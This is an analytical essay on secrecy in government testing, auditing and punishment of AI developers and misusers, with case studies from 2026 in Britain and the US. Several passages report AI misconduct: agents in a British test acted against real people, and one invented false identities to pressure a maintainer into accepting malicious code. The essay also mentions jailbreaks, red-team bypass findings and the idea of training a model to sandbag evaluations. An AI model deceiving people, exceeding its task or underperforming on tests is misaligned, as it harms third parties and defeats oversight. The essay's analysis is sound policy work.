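# Secrecy in the testing, auditing and punishment of AI developers and misusers

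## What can be kept secret, from whom, and how publicity is supposed to deter

Governments test AI models for dangerous abilities, outside auditors examine the companies that build them, and regulators punish companies that break rules. The companies also ban customers who use the models for crime. This work can reveal that a model can break into computer networks, that a company skipped a safety check it had promised, or that a customer seems to be planning violence. Publishing such findings can warn the people at risk, damage the offender's reputation and deter others from doing the same. It can also give criminals a working method or make a test unreliable for later models.

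A government that discovers that a model is dangerous, or that a company has broken a rule, has to decide whom to tell. It can tell only the company and leave it to fix the fault. Or it can also tell the company's competitors, whose models may have the same fault, the legislature, or the public.

Britain faced this choice after 28 July 2026, when its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models (the most capable of their time), noticed data leaving one of its systems during a test of hacking skill. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents, meaning models that work through a task on their own, had acted against real people and organisations on the open internet in 10 of 122 runs. One agent invented false identities and used them to press the maintainer of a public software project to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI told GitHub,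 which hosted the project, contacted others affected, and then published an account that named both models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions AISI counted, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

On the day that account came out, White House officials met the leading AI companies to preview a new framework for testing models before release. The administration reportedly did not plan to make the framework public, according to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks*. Britain had published a finding, while the United States was withholding a set of rules. The reasons for keeping one secret do not apply to the other, so the two events do not show that Britain is more open than the United States.

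### Who tests, audits and punishes

AISI runs capability tests, which measure what a model can do, especially dangerous things such as finding and exploiting software flaws. It has no power to punish. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as AISI then called itself, wrote that it was not a regulator and was not responsible for companies' decisions to release a model. Much of its influence therefore depends on who learns of its findings.

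An audit examines more of the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as rigorous third-party checking of a developer's safety and security claims, with access to information the public cannot see. This includes training records, staff interviews, the company's internal use of its models and how its managers decide what is safe. Today auditors usually get this access through a one-off contract whose terms outsiders rarely see, and Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence an audit's timing, scope and publication. An auditor may therefore have little say over who else learns what it found.

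Regulators such as the European Commission and the US Commerce Department have legal authority to enforce rules. Enforcement here means any official step that makes someone comply or penalizes them for not complying, from a private warning to a fine or a ban. Companies also take similar steps privately against misusers, the people and groups who use an AI system for crime or other serious harm. A company can close a misuser's account without going to court or telling anyone else.

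### Six things to publish or withhold

Six things about a test or penalty can each be public or secret: the rules, the fact that a test or case exists, the name of the party, the test method, the finding, and the penalty. Officials can disclose any combination of these. In its account of the July incident, AISI disclosed that the test had happened, which models were involved, what they did and the broad conditions (open internet access, with the developers' misuse filters switched off). On 28 September 2026 AISI again published a name with a finding, reporting that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked the software supply chain without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models. Yet the institute's 2024 policy was to keep the details of its methods confidential, to prevent manipulation of the tests, and to publish only selected results.

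Secrecy is easiest to justify for testing methods. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department (ISED), sets a default of maximum transparency but allows exceptions. Some test questions come with answers that explain how to build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. A full record of how testers got round a model's safeguards would show others how to do the same. Published questions also tend to end up in the training data of later models, which inflates those models' scores. For dangerous datasets, the guide recommends that evaluators describe how they built and checked the material, perhaps with made-up examples, but withhold the contents.

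None of this is a reason to hide a company's name or the fact that it paid a fine. Officials who want to hide those need other arguments, and the legal scholar David Pozen collects the usual ones in *Deep Secrecy* (2010). Secrecy keeps useful information from people who would do harm with it, including suspects in an investigation. It lets officials argue frankly and change their minds. It protects the privacy and reputation of people and organisations. It also saves officials the work of going through records item by item to decide what to release.

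Protecting companies' reputations deserves some weight because test results are easy to misread. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, the range in which its score on similar questions would be expected to fall, runs from 74 to 89. A rival with 87 correct answers may be no better. If an agency published only the two scores, the first company could lose customers because of statistical noise, which is a reason to publish the intervals too rather than publish nothing.

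### From whom, and for how long

ISED divides the recipients of test results into three groups: the public; trusted bodies, such as governments and independent overseers; and the developers who must fix the fault. Developers may need every detail, including the exact weakness, while the public should get enough to understand and judge the result. Brundage and colleagues recommend much the same for audits, where boards, executives and in some cases regulators would get full reports and everyone else would get redacted or summarised ones.

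Punishment calls for a longer list of audiences, because each can do something different with the news:

- The party itself can fix the fault, or contest the finding.
- Rival firms can check their own models and reconsider their own conduct.
- Legislators can change the law, or ask why an agency did nothing.
- Courts can decide whether a penalty was lawful, provided someone brings the case to them.
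- Members of the public, as customers, workers and investors, can take their business, labour or money elsewhere.

ISED's scheme does not list rival firms as a separate audience. That makes sense for a guide to sharing test results, but it would be a serious gap in a policy on penalties.

Sharing a secret with even a few more people can matter. Pozen imagines a Central Intelligence Agency plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister, known only to the agency's leaders and a few White House officials. If a handful of Justice Department lawyers were also told, the plot might well be abandoned, because their job is to enforce laws that forbid it. This could happen without the public learning anything. Similarly, a testing institute could have this kind of effect by sharing a safety finding with a regulator, without publishing it.

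How long to keep something secret is a separate choice. AISI withheld its account until it had notified GitHub and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind. There is less reason to hide a software flaw once someone has repaired it, and no reason to hide an investigation from its suspect once it is over, but test questions are useful only while they stay hidden. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their models, so a report that appears a year late may warn people about a product no longer in use. Delay also has a political drawback, according to Pozen, because disclosure does far more for outside control if it comes while people can still influence the decision.

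### Shallow and deep secrets

People can contest a secret only if they know it exists. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele distinguished secrets on this basis in 1988 for disputes between private parties, and Pozen adapted the distinction to the state. He calls a secret shallow if ordinary citizens understand that officials are denying them relevant information and can estimate its content to some degree. He calls it deep if a small group of similarly placed officials hides its existence from the public and from other officials, so that outsiders cannot learn of it, check it or influence how the group uses it. Most secrets lie somewhere between, and Pozen places them by how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they know it.

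The American testing framework is a shallow secret because the public knows it exists. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the White House had finalised it in August but not released it, so readers knew what to ask for. They may not get an answer, but people can't request a document they have never heard of. Unredacted's *What is deep secrecy* (2010) makes this point about the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the US law that lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency withholds them.

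One deep secret was a ban that OpenAI imposed in June 2025. Its automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account for possible violent misuse, staff reviewed it, and the company closed it without telling the police. Eight months later, Canadian police alleged that the account's owner had killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). During those eight months, the police could not have asked about the ban because they had no reason to suspect it existed. O’Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had seen no credible and imminent planning, and that the company would now refer the same account to the police under its revised criteria.

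How deep that secret was depends on how one describes it. Anyone could have known that OpenAI closes accounts for violent misuse, but outsiders could not have known that it had closed this one. Pozen calls this the problem of specification, and it recurs whenever an agency announces a general policy and hides the individual cases. The episode does not show that companies should publish the names of people they ban, since most of those people have a fair claim to privacy and the audience that mattered here was the police. But O'Leary wrote that OpenAI discovered only after the name became public that the same person had used a second account, which its system for catching repeat offenders had missed.

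An unpublished US government study falls between the two. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems in an exercise run with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and found 139 new ways around the safeguards. The participants knew about the exercise, and company representatives attended. The completed report was never published, reportedly because officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. ISED's reasoning would support keeping the 139 techniques from the public but not withholding the whole report, and its reasons for withholding don't include avoiding political conflict.

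### How a penalty deters

A penalty can deter the offender from offending again, which is called specific deterrence, and can deter others who might offend, which is called general deterrence. A secret fine can deter the company that pays it, but it can hardly deter others unless they hear about it.

Two centuries ago, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham distinguished between the real and apparent value of a punishment in *The Rationale of Punishment*. The real value is what the punishment actually inflicts, and the apparent value is what a person tempted to offend expects it to inflict. Bentham argued that the real punishment is the expense and that it is "the apparent punishment that gives the profit." A penalty that nobody hears about therefore harms the offender in full but does very little to deter others.

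Economists later gave the idea a simple arithmetic, starting from Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*. A would-be offender weighs the gain from breaking a rule against the likely cost. For a company, that cost includes the fine and also the reputational penalty, which is whatever it loses because customers, workers or investors learn of the offence. The rule deters when

perceived chance of penalty × (fine + reputational penalty) > gain.

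Publicity could determine whether a fine deters a company. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI company would gain $10 million by skipping a required safety test and estimates a 20% chance of being fined $20 million. If the fine stays secret, the expected cost is 20% of $20 million, or $4 million, so skipping the test is profitable. If the fine is public and the news costs the company another $60 million in lost business, the expected cost is 20% of $80 million, or $16 million, which is more than the company would gain.

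If the company has never heard of an earlier case and thinks the chance is only 5%, even the public penalty has an expected cost of 4 million.

| Perceived chance of penalty | Expected cost, secret fine | Expected cost, public fine |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 million | 16 million |
| 5% | 1 million | 4 million |

Publicity raises the expected cost because news of past cases raises the perceived chance and naming the company in the news causes the reputational loss. An agency could achieve the first effect without the second by publishing its penalties with the names removed. In the example, that might raise the perceived chance from 5% to 20%, but without the reputational loss the expected cost would be 4 million, still well below the gain, compared with 16 million with both effects.

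In theory, the agency could keep everything secret and deter violations with larger fines. If a company would gain 10 million from a violation and thought it had a 20% chance of being fined, a secret fine would deter it if the fine exceeded 50 million. If the company put the chance at 5%, the fine would have to exceed 200 million, and companies that never heard about such fines would have no reason to revise the 5% estimate.

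The formula is crude. It treats a company as a single calculating decision-maker that is indifferent to risk, and it gives no way to estimate the numbers it uses. Only observation can show whether publicity deters anyone in practice. That depends partly on whether other companies learn of penalties, since an unread notice on an agency's website changes no one's estimate. It also depends on whether customers and investors react. If they don't, the 60 million in the example falls towards zero. A criminal gang may have no respectable customers to lose.

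Publicity may also change how the enforcer behaves. Pozen argues that when more kinds of people know about a matter, and know earlier, officials' decisions tend to be slower, better documented and acceptable from more points of view, though not necessarily better. The official in the example controls only 20 million of an 80 million penalty. She may bring fewer cases or settle for a warning because she knows that publication will quadruple the damage. She may instead bring more cases because legislators and reporters will see what she let pass. Either response changes the chance of a penalty, and therefore the result of the calculation.

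## The United States' classified tests of frontier models

Before June 2026 the US government tested frontier models mainly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. It was still CAISI during the events of summer 2026 but has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

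### Forty evaluations and a handful of reports

CAISI could test an unreleased model only if the developer agreed. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024, and in May 2026 Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often gave CAISI versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers could see everything the model could do. The 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators.

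CAISI did publish some findings. It reported on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. It also found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. Under certain conditions, an attacker could use them to take over a session and impersonate the user, and CAISI's trial attack worked about half the time. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, and the public heard about them afterwards.

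Some accounts give a much larger figure. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), for example, credits CAISI with more than 40 published evaluations. The number comes from NIST's press release of 5 May 2026, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which stated that CAISI had "completed" more than 40. Some were on models that were still unreleased. In early December 2026, NIST listed about 20 publications and announcements by CAISI, of which only six concerned tests of particular models. Three of those six came out after June. The list may be incomplete, but CAISI evidently kept most of its results private long before it was ordered to.

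The unit was also losing influence inside the government. The White House removed the unit's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started in April, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, a section of its website about the three new testing agreements. The agreements were already publicly known, so the deletion could not make them a deep secret, but it did make them harder to look up.

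### The June order and the halt

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order itself is public and appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave a group of agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up two things.

One was a "classified benchmarking process", which would use a set of tasks to measure and compare how well models can carry out or assist cyberattacks. The agencies would use the process to set a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

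The other was a voluntary framework for dealing with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", organisations that receive a model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The government helps choose the partners. Under the order's wording, the 30 days run up to the release to partners, which may come before the public release that press accounts usually give as the end point. The order also bars these provisions from being read as authorising a compulsory licence.

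The order does not mention CAISI. A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the unit to pause its public reports while the agencies carried out the order. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's account, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal's unnamed sources linked the instruction to concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people mount cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI would continue testing and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman called the president's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort", but that statement did not explain the pause.

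The Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross on 26 June asking him to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Budd supported the NSA's involvement. He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek's security weaknesses had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

CAISI kept publishing reports on Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared on 17 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test with AISI of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, appeared six days later, and a report on another Z.ai model followed. These reports may leave out more than the earlier ones. The Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained in August that CAISI had reportedly dropped its findings on how Chinese models manipulate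 content.

NIST's list shows no comparable report on a new American model after the order. The Kimi K3 report includes American models as an unnamed group. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" completed 28.5. Readers can tell that Moonshot was behind, but not which American company built the model best at breaking into networks. The GLM-5.2 assessment named two American models for comparison, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, but both had been on the market for months. In practice, the pause seems to have applied to results that would single out a leading American model.

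### What companies learned about the framework

On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already commented on a draft. On 4 August White House staff went through the document with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Officials meant to keep the text private but told the companies they would hold a public event to promote it later that month, according to the news site Semafor.

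Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people who were briefed that day and spoke to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". It excludes open models, whose files anyone can download and run, and provides that nothing in it restricts them after release. During a review, the government would hold the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could access it and keep detailed logs of who did. Officials from several offices would take part. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to the version they meant to release.

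Excluding open models leaves a sizeable gap. In the joint British and American test, Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Nobody can withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it. But the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, which would be very unlikely to volunteer them to the NSA before release.

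In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said the public still did not know, among other things, which models the framework covered, who had access to the framework, or whether models could be shared with foreign governments. At the end of that month, the administration declined to release key documents about the framework, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

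It is easy to speak of all this as one classified programme, but much of it isn't classified.

| Element | Status | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| The executive order | Public | Everyone |
| Test tasks and methods | Classified | Officials with clearance |
| Threshold for a covered model | Classified, according to Axios | Officials, and developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| The framework | Unclassified but unpublished | Officials and the companies they briefed |
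| Criteria for choosing trusted partners | Unpublished | Unclear |
| CAISI's results on new American models | Unpublished since June | Government agencies |
| CAISI's results on Chinese models | Public, at least in part | Everyone |

Officials cannot cite the law on classified information to justify withholding the framework, because they have not classified it. The White House official who spoke to Axios conceded this, but said that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". An agency has no general duty to publish every unclassified document, but the lack of such a duty is not a reason to withhold this one.

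### Could attackers use the results?

The administration has not explained why the tests should be secret, but the reported concern about Mythos suggests part of an argument. Testers look for the most dangerous things a model can do. If they publish their findings, criminals learn which model to use, what to ask it for and how well its safeguards hold. The government can instead share the findings privately with the developer, who can fix the faults.

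The argument is convincing for detailed findings. If CAISI had described the two ChatGPT Agent flaws on the day it found them, attackers could have used them until OpenAI fixed them. The NSA's test tasks may be even more sensitive. If the agency builds them around unfixed software flaws, publishing the tasks would expose every system that runs the software.

A score gives an attacker much less. If he reads that one model solves 70% of a set of expert hacking tasks and another solves 50%, he might choose the better one. But he could also find out which is better by trying both, or by consulting ExploitBench, a public 41-task benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that CAISI itself used on Kimi K3. If the better model hasn't been released yet, he cannot use it. A hospital or bank could use the same score to decide how urgently to repair its systems. Publication is harder to justify when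 a result reveals an ability nobody suspected, because attackers might not have thought to try it. A delay makes sense in that case, at least until defenders have been warned.

CAISI's conduct since June does not fit the idea that test results are too dangerous to publish. In the Kimi K3 report, published on 23 July, CAISI and AISI wrote that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. Anyone looking for a hacking tool could have read this four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to make the model downloadable.

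A defender of the policy could answer that an American developer will usually fix a fault if the government asks, whereas Moonshot may not, and no one can fix copies already on other people's computers. With a Chinese open model, a public warning may be the only protection the government can offer. This distinction is sensible, but it justifies silence about an American model only until the developer fixes the fault, which took a day in ChatGPT Agent's case.

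### Could companies prepare for a known test?

The other argument for secrecy is that a developer who knows what the government will check can prepare for exactly that and neglect the rest. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), the economist Edward Lazear worked out when secrecy is the better policy. He starts with police who cannot watch every road. If they announce where they will be, drivers obey the limit there and speed everywhere else. If they keep their positions secret, every road carries the same small risk of a fine. Drivers then slow down everywhere if the expected fine outweighs the benefit of speeding, and nowhere if it doesn't. So secrecy works better when fines are high or police are plentiful. When fines are low and police are few, it is better to announce the positions, so that people drive safely on at least some roads. Lazear applies the same reasoning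 to school exams, where pupils who find learning hard may give up on a broad syllabus and learn more if they know what the exam will cover.

The same calculation applies to an AI developer, again with invented numbers. Suppose a model needs safeguards against 100 kinds of dangerous request, each safeguard costs $1 million to build, and the government has time to check 10 of them. If the government keeps its choice secret, each missing safeguard has a 10% chance of being discovered. With a penalty of $20 million for each one found, the expected penalty for omitting a safeguard is $2 million, which is more than it costs to build, so the company builds all 100. With a penalty of $5 million, the expected penalty is only $500,000, and the company builds none. If the government announces its 10 checks in advance, the company builds only those 10 at either penalty.

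| Penalty for each missing safeguard found | Safeguards built if the checks are secret | Safeguards built if the checks are announced |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 100 | 10 |
| $5 million | 0 | 10 |

Secrecy therefore gives both the best and the worst result in the table, depending on the penalty. The American framework is voluntary, and the order sets no penalty for a developer that does badly or declines to take part. The government does have other powers, including the one it used in June to order two Anthropic models offline, and a developer who fears something similar might take care over everything it could be tested on. But if developers expect no consequences, they have little reason to prepare for tests whose contents are secret, and Lazear's model would favour announcing at least the topics.

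The case for secrecy is stronger for the NSA's benchmark than for a speed trap, because the benchmark's immediate purpose is to measure what a model can do. A developer who had the questions could use them to inflate the model's score, or could train the model to answer them badly so that it stayed below the threshold and escaped review. Either would mislead officials, whatever the size of the penalty.

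The risk of cheating does not justify hiding the subjects of the test or the scores. AISI discloses that it uses 95 narrow hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, in areas such as web exploitation and cryptography. Knowing this would do little to help a developer cheat. The Kimi K3 report used private benchmarks as well as public ones and still included the results.

### Thresholds and procedures

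In Lazear's example, the police hide their positions, but drivers know the speed limit and the fine. Without knowing the fine, drivers couldn't weigh it against the benefit of speeding, and without knowing the limit, they couldn't be sure of obeying it. His model doesn't support hiding the rules, and a hidden threshold for covered models is closer to a hidden speed limit than to a hidden patrol car.

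For decades, American export controls combined public thresholds with classified methods of assessment. The government published the thresholds for sensitive technology, such as the length of encryption keys or the performance of computer hardware, so companies could tell whether the rules applied to them. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes the same for frontier models. Officials would publish the categories of ability that trigger a review, the time limit for a review and what happens when it expires, and yearly figures on the number of models reviewed and the outcomes. Specific technical findings would stay classified.

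The best argument against De Mooy is that companies game published thresholds, which she concedes for thresholds based on computing power. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in training, and some American proposals have used 10²⁶. A developer can train a model just under the threshold, or add dangerous abilities afterwards with methods that need little computation. An NSA official could reasonably expect companies to game a published score on a hacking test too. A hostile government might also learn from an exact threshold which attacks worry the agency most.

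But developers are the ones with a motive to keep their models under the threshold, and the order lets the NSA share its assessments with them. If officials tell Anthropic or OpenAI the threshold, keeping it from legislators and university researchers does nothing to prevent gaming. If officials tell nobody, developers may not know in advance whether a model will be covered, as the law firm Ropes & Gray warns, and they can't easily plan a training run or a release. Publishing the categories while keeping the exact scores classified would solve most of these problems. It would probably help a determined adversary only a little, since the order already makes public that the tests are about cyberattacks.

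Neither argument for secrecy applies to the procedures. Knowing how a company can appeal wouldn't help a criminal, or help a developer train a model to pass the tests. But a company waiting for permission to sell its product has a strong interest in knowing when the 30 days begin and whether officials can extend them. De Mooy points to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which was available only to selected users for two weeks in the summer of 2026. She found that the start of the review period, the grounds for extending it and the consequences of its running out were all undefined.

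Officials may be keeping the terms secret so that they can change them as they learn, without having to defend each version. That is a fair reason to withhold a draft, but a weaker one for withholding a finished document. Companies also need protection for the trade secrets they hand over, but a rule that promises this protection can itself be public. Forlini reported that it was unclear whether the motive was national security, a wish to avoid comment from outside experts, or something else. Semafor asked the White House for its reasons and got no answer.

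### Companies that have read the rules

Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a secret framework helps the companies that have seen it. They can design a model and time its release with the review in mind, while their competitors may first learn the terms when an official calls. Three of the companies that have seen the framework commented on the draft. Stan also reports that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the framework published, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

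The choice of trusted partners may increase the advantage, because those organisations get to use the strongest models before anyone else. In August, De Mooy put the number of organisations with access at roughly 100 and found no published criteria for joining them. The government has since taken control of the partner lists for Anthropic's and OpenAI's early-access programmes, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House says participation is voluntary.

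Secrecy could also defeat the framework's purpose. People in the industry told Semafor that companies that had not been briefed might not opt in, because they knew too little about what they would be agreeing to. The Congressional Research Service had already warned in July that a voluntary scheme would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. Nobody has yet shown that a developer stayed out for this reason, but the prediction is plausible, because a company's lawyers would want to see the terms before the company gave an unreleased model to an intelligence agency.

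The administration's only reply on this point was that it was talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. That narrows the gap, which is narrower still if the framework covers only the most advanced closed models, since most small companies would then have nothing to submit. They would still need to know when they were nearing the threshold. The clause protecting open models would reassure open-source developers, but they know of it only from a news report and cannot rely on wording they have never seen.

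Critics with different politics think the framework is voluntary only in name. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime", and the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached the same conclusion. If they are right, secrecy does more harm than it would in a voluntary scheme, because a company that needs a licence has to know the criteria to meet them, whereas it could ignore an optional programme.

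### Britain still publishes results

AISI depends on developers for early access just as CAISI does, and it publishes results about their models by name. It reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of 71.4% on its expert-level hacking tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* relayed the scores of Anthropic's Mythos Preview (68.6%), GPT-5.4 (52.4%) and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 (48.6%). AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws together two years of its tests, and in June 2026 the institute announced that it was making parts of its testing software public. So a government can keep its test questions secret and still tell the public how American models score, and for years American companies kept giving AISI their models on those terms.

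In September 2026 it began to look as if developers might stop giving Britain's AISI access to new models before release. Anthropic reportedly did not give the institute access to Mythos 5.1 and did not explain why (IT Pro, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The British government replied that it was still working with Anthropic and that only the previous week it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of release. Later that month the White House asked Anthropic to keep Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI to keep GPT-6 Sol and Luna, from AISI until American officials had reviewed them, according to a Politico report summarised in Kelly (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The companies had already released the models on 22 September, so any British test would come too late to inform the launch.

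In August, AISI published an embarrassing account of what Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did during a test, and within weeks it was losing access to new models. The reported reason was a policy of reviewing new frontier models in the United States first. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy all along and that "they're American companies". Nothing in the reports shows that either company objected to AISI's publications. Britain's openness still depends on American cooperation, because AISI cannot publish a pre-release result for a model it receives after the launch.

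## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

The American testing framework is voluntary, but the government has other ways to stop a release. Ten days after President Trump signed the executive order that called for the framework, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter that led the company to switch off its two most powerful models worldwide. A leak made the letter's wording public four days later.

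### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong protections against misuse and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer protections and was available only to a small group of partners, for defensive security work.

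On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around its safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and would not explain the threat. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). If the source is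 right, the 90-minute deadline was set by phone, not in the letter, and Anthropic did not meet it. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees and took effect immediately. Lutnick did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned the models off for everyone.

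Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, dropping the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) counted more than 100 of them. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and kept the controls on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls. 9to5Mac reported that in return Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. General users got Fable 5 back on 1 July.

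### How an is-informed letter works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, normally sets licence requirements through published regulations. It can also notify a single company, in an is-informed letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately. BIS's power to send these letters rests on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the executive broad authority over exports with both civilian and military uses. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein explained in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that these letters appeal to BIS mainly because they let it skip the public notice and comment that usually precede a new rule.

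Before June 2026 BIS had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes letters that require an American exporter to get a licence before supplying particular customers who may be involved in weapons programmes. The government does not publish the letters, though it often follows them with public restrictions.

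Privacy makes sense in a case like that. If the letter were published, the Chinese customer would learn that American officials suspect it, and the exporter's competitors would learn who its customers are. But privacy is not required by the regulation Lutnick used, under which BIS may notify a company individually or publish the notice in the Federal Register. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic restricted every foreign national in the world, so publishing it would not have tipped off a suspect customer.

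Courts have limited power to review these letters. In Title 50 of the U.S. Code, Congress exempted export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts strike down arbitrary agency decisions. A company therefore cannot make the usual argument that the agency's decision was arbitrary, but it can still argue that the agency exceeded the powers Congress gave it. Lawfare made this argument about a different national security law, reading a similar bar on review as protecting only actions within the statute.

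Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, made that argument in a lawsuit filed on 23 June, a week before the controls ended. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's developers include Canadians working in Canada, who lost access overnight, and that the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". One of its lawyers, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), said the real issue was whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Legion dropped the case after access returned, so the court never decided it. Courts will usually not have time to rule on an order that, like this one, lasts only 18 days.

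### Four days of guessing at the legal basis

Until the letter leaked, outside lawyers had to guess its legal basis. Rozenshtein correctly identified the Export Control Reform Act and the is-informed letter. Just Security named the same act, but it described a power over exports that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction, and Lutnick had used a different one.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, and lawyers could then check the provisions themselves. Lutnick had cited two:

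- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.
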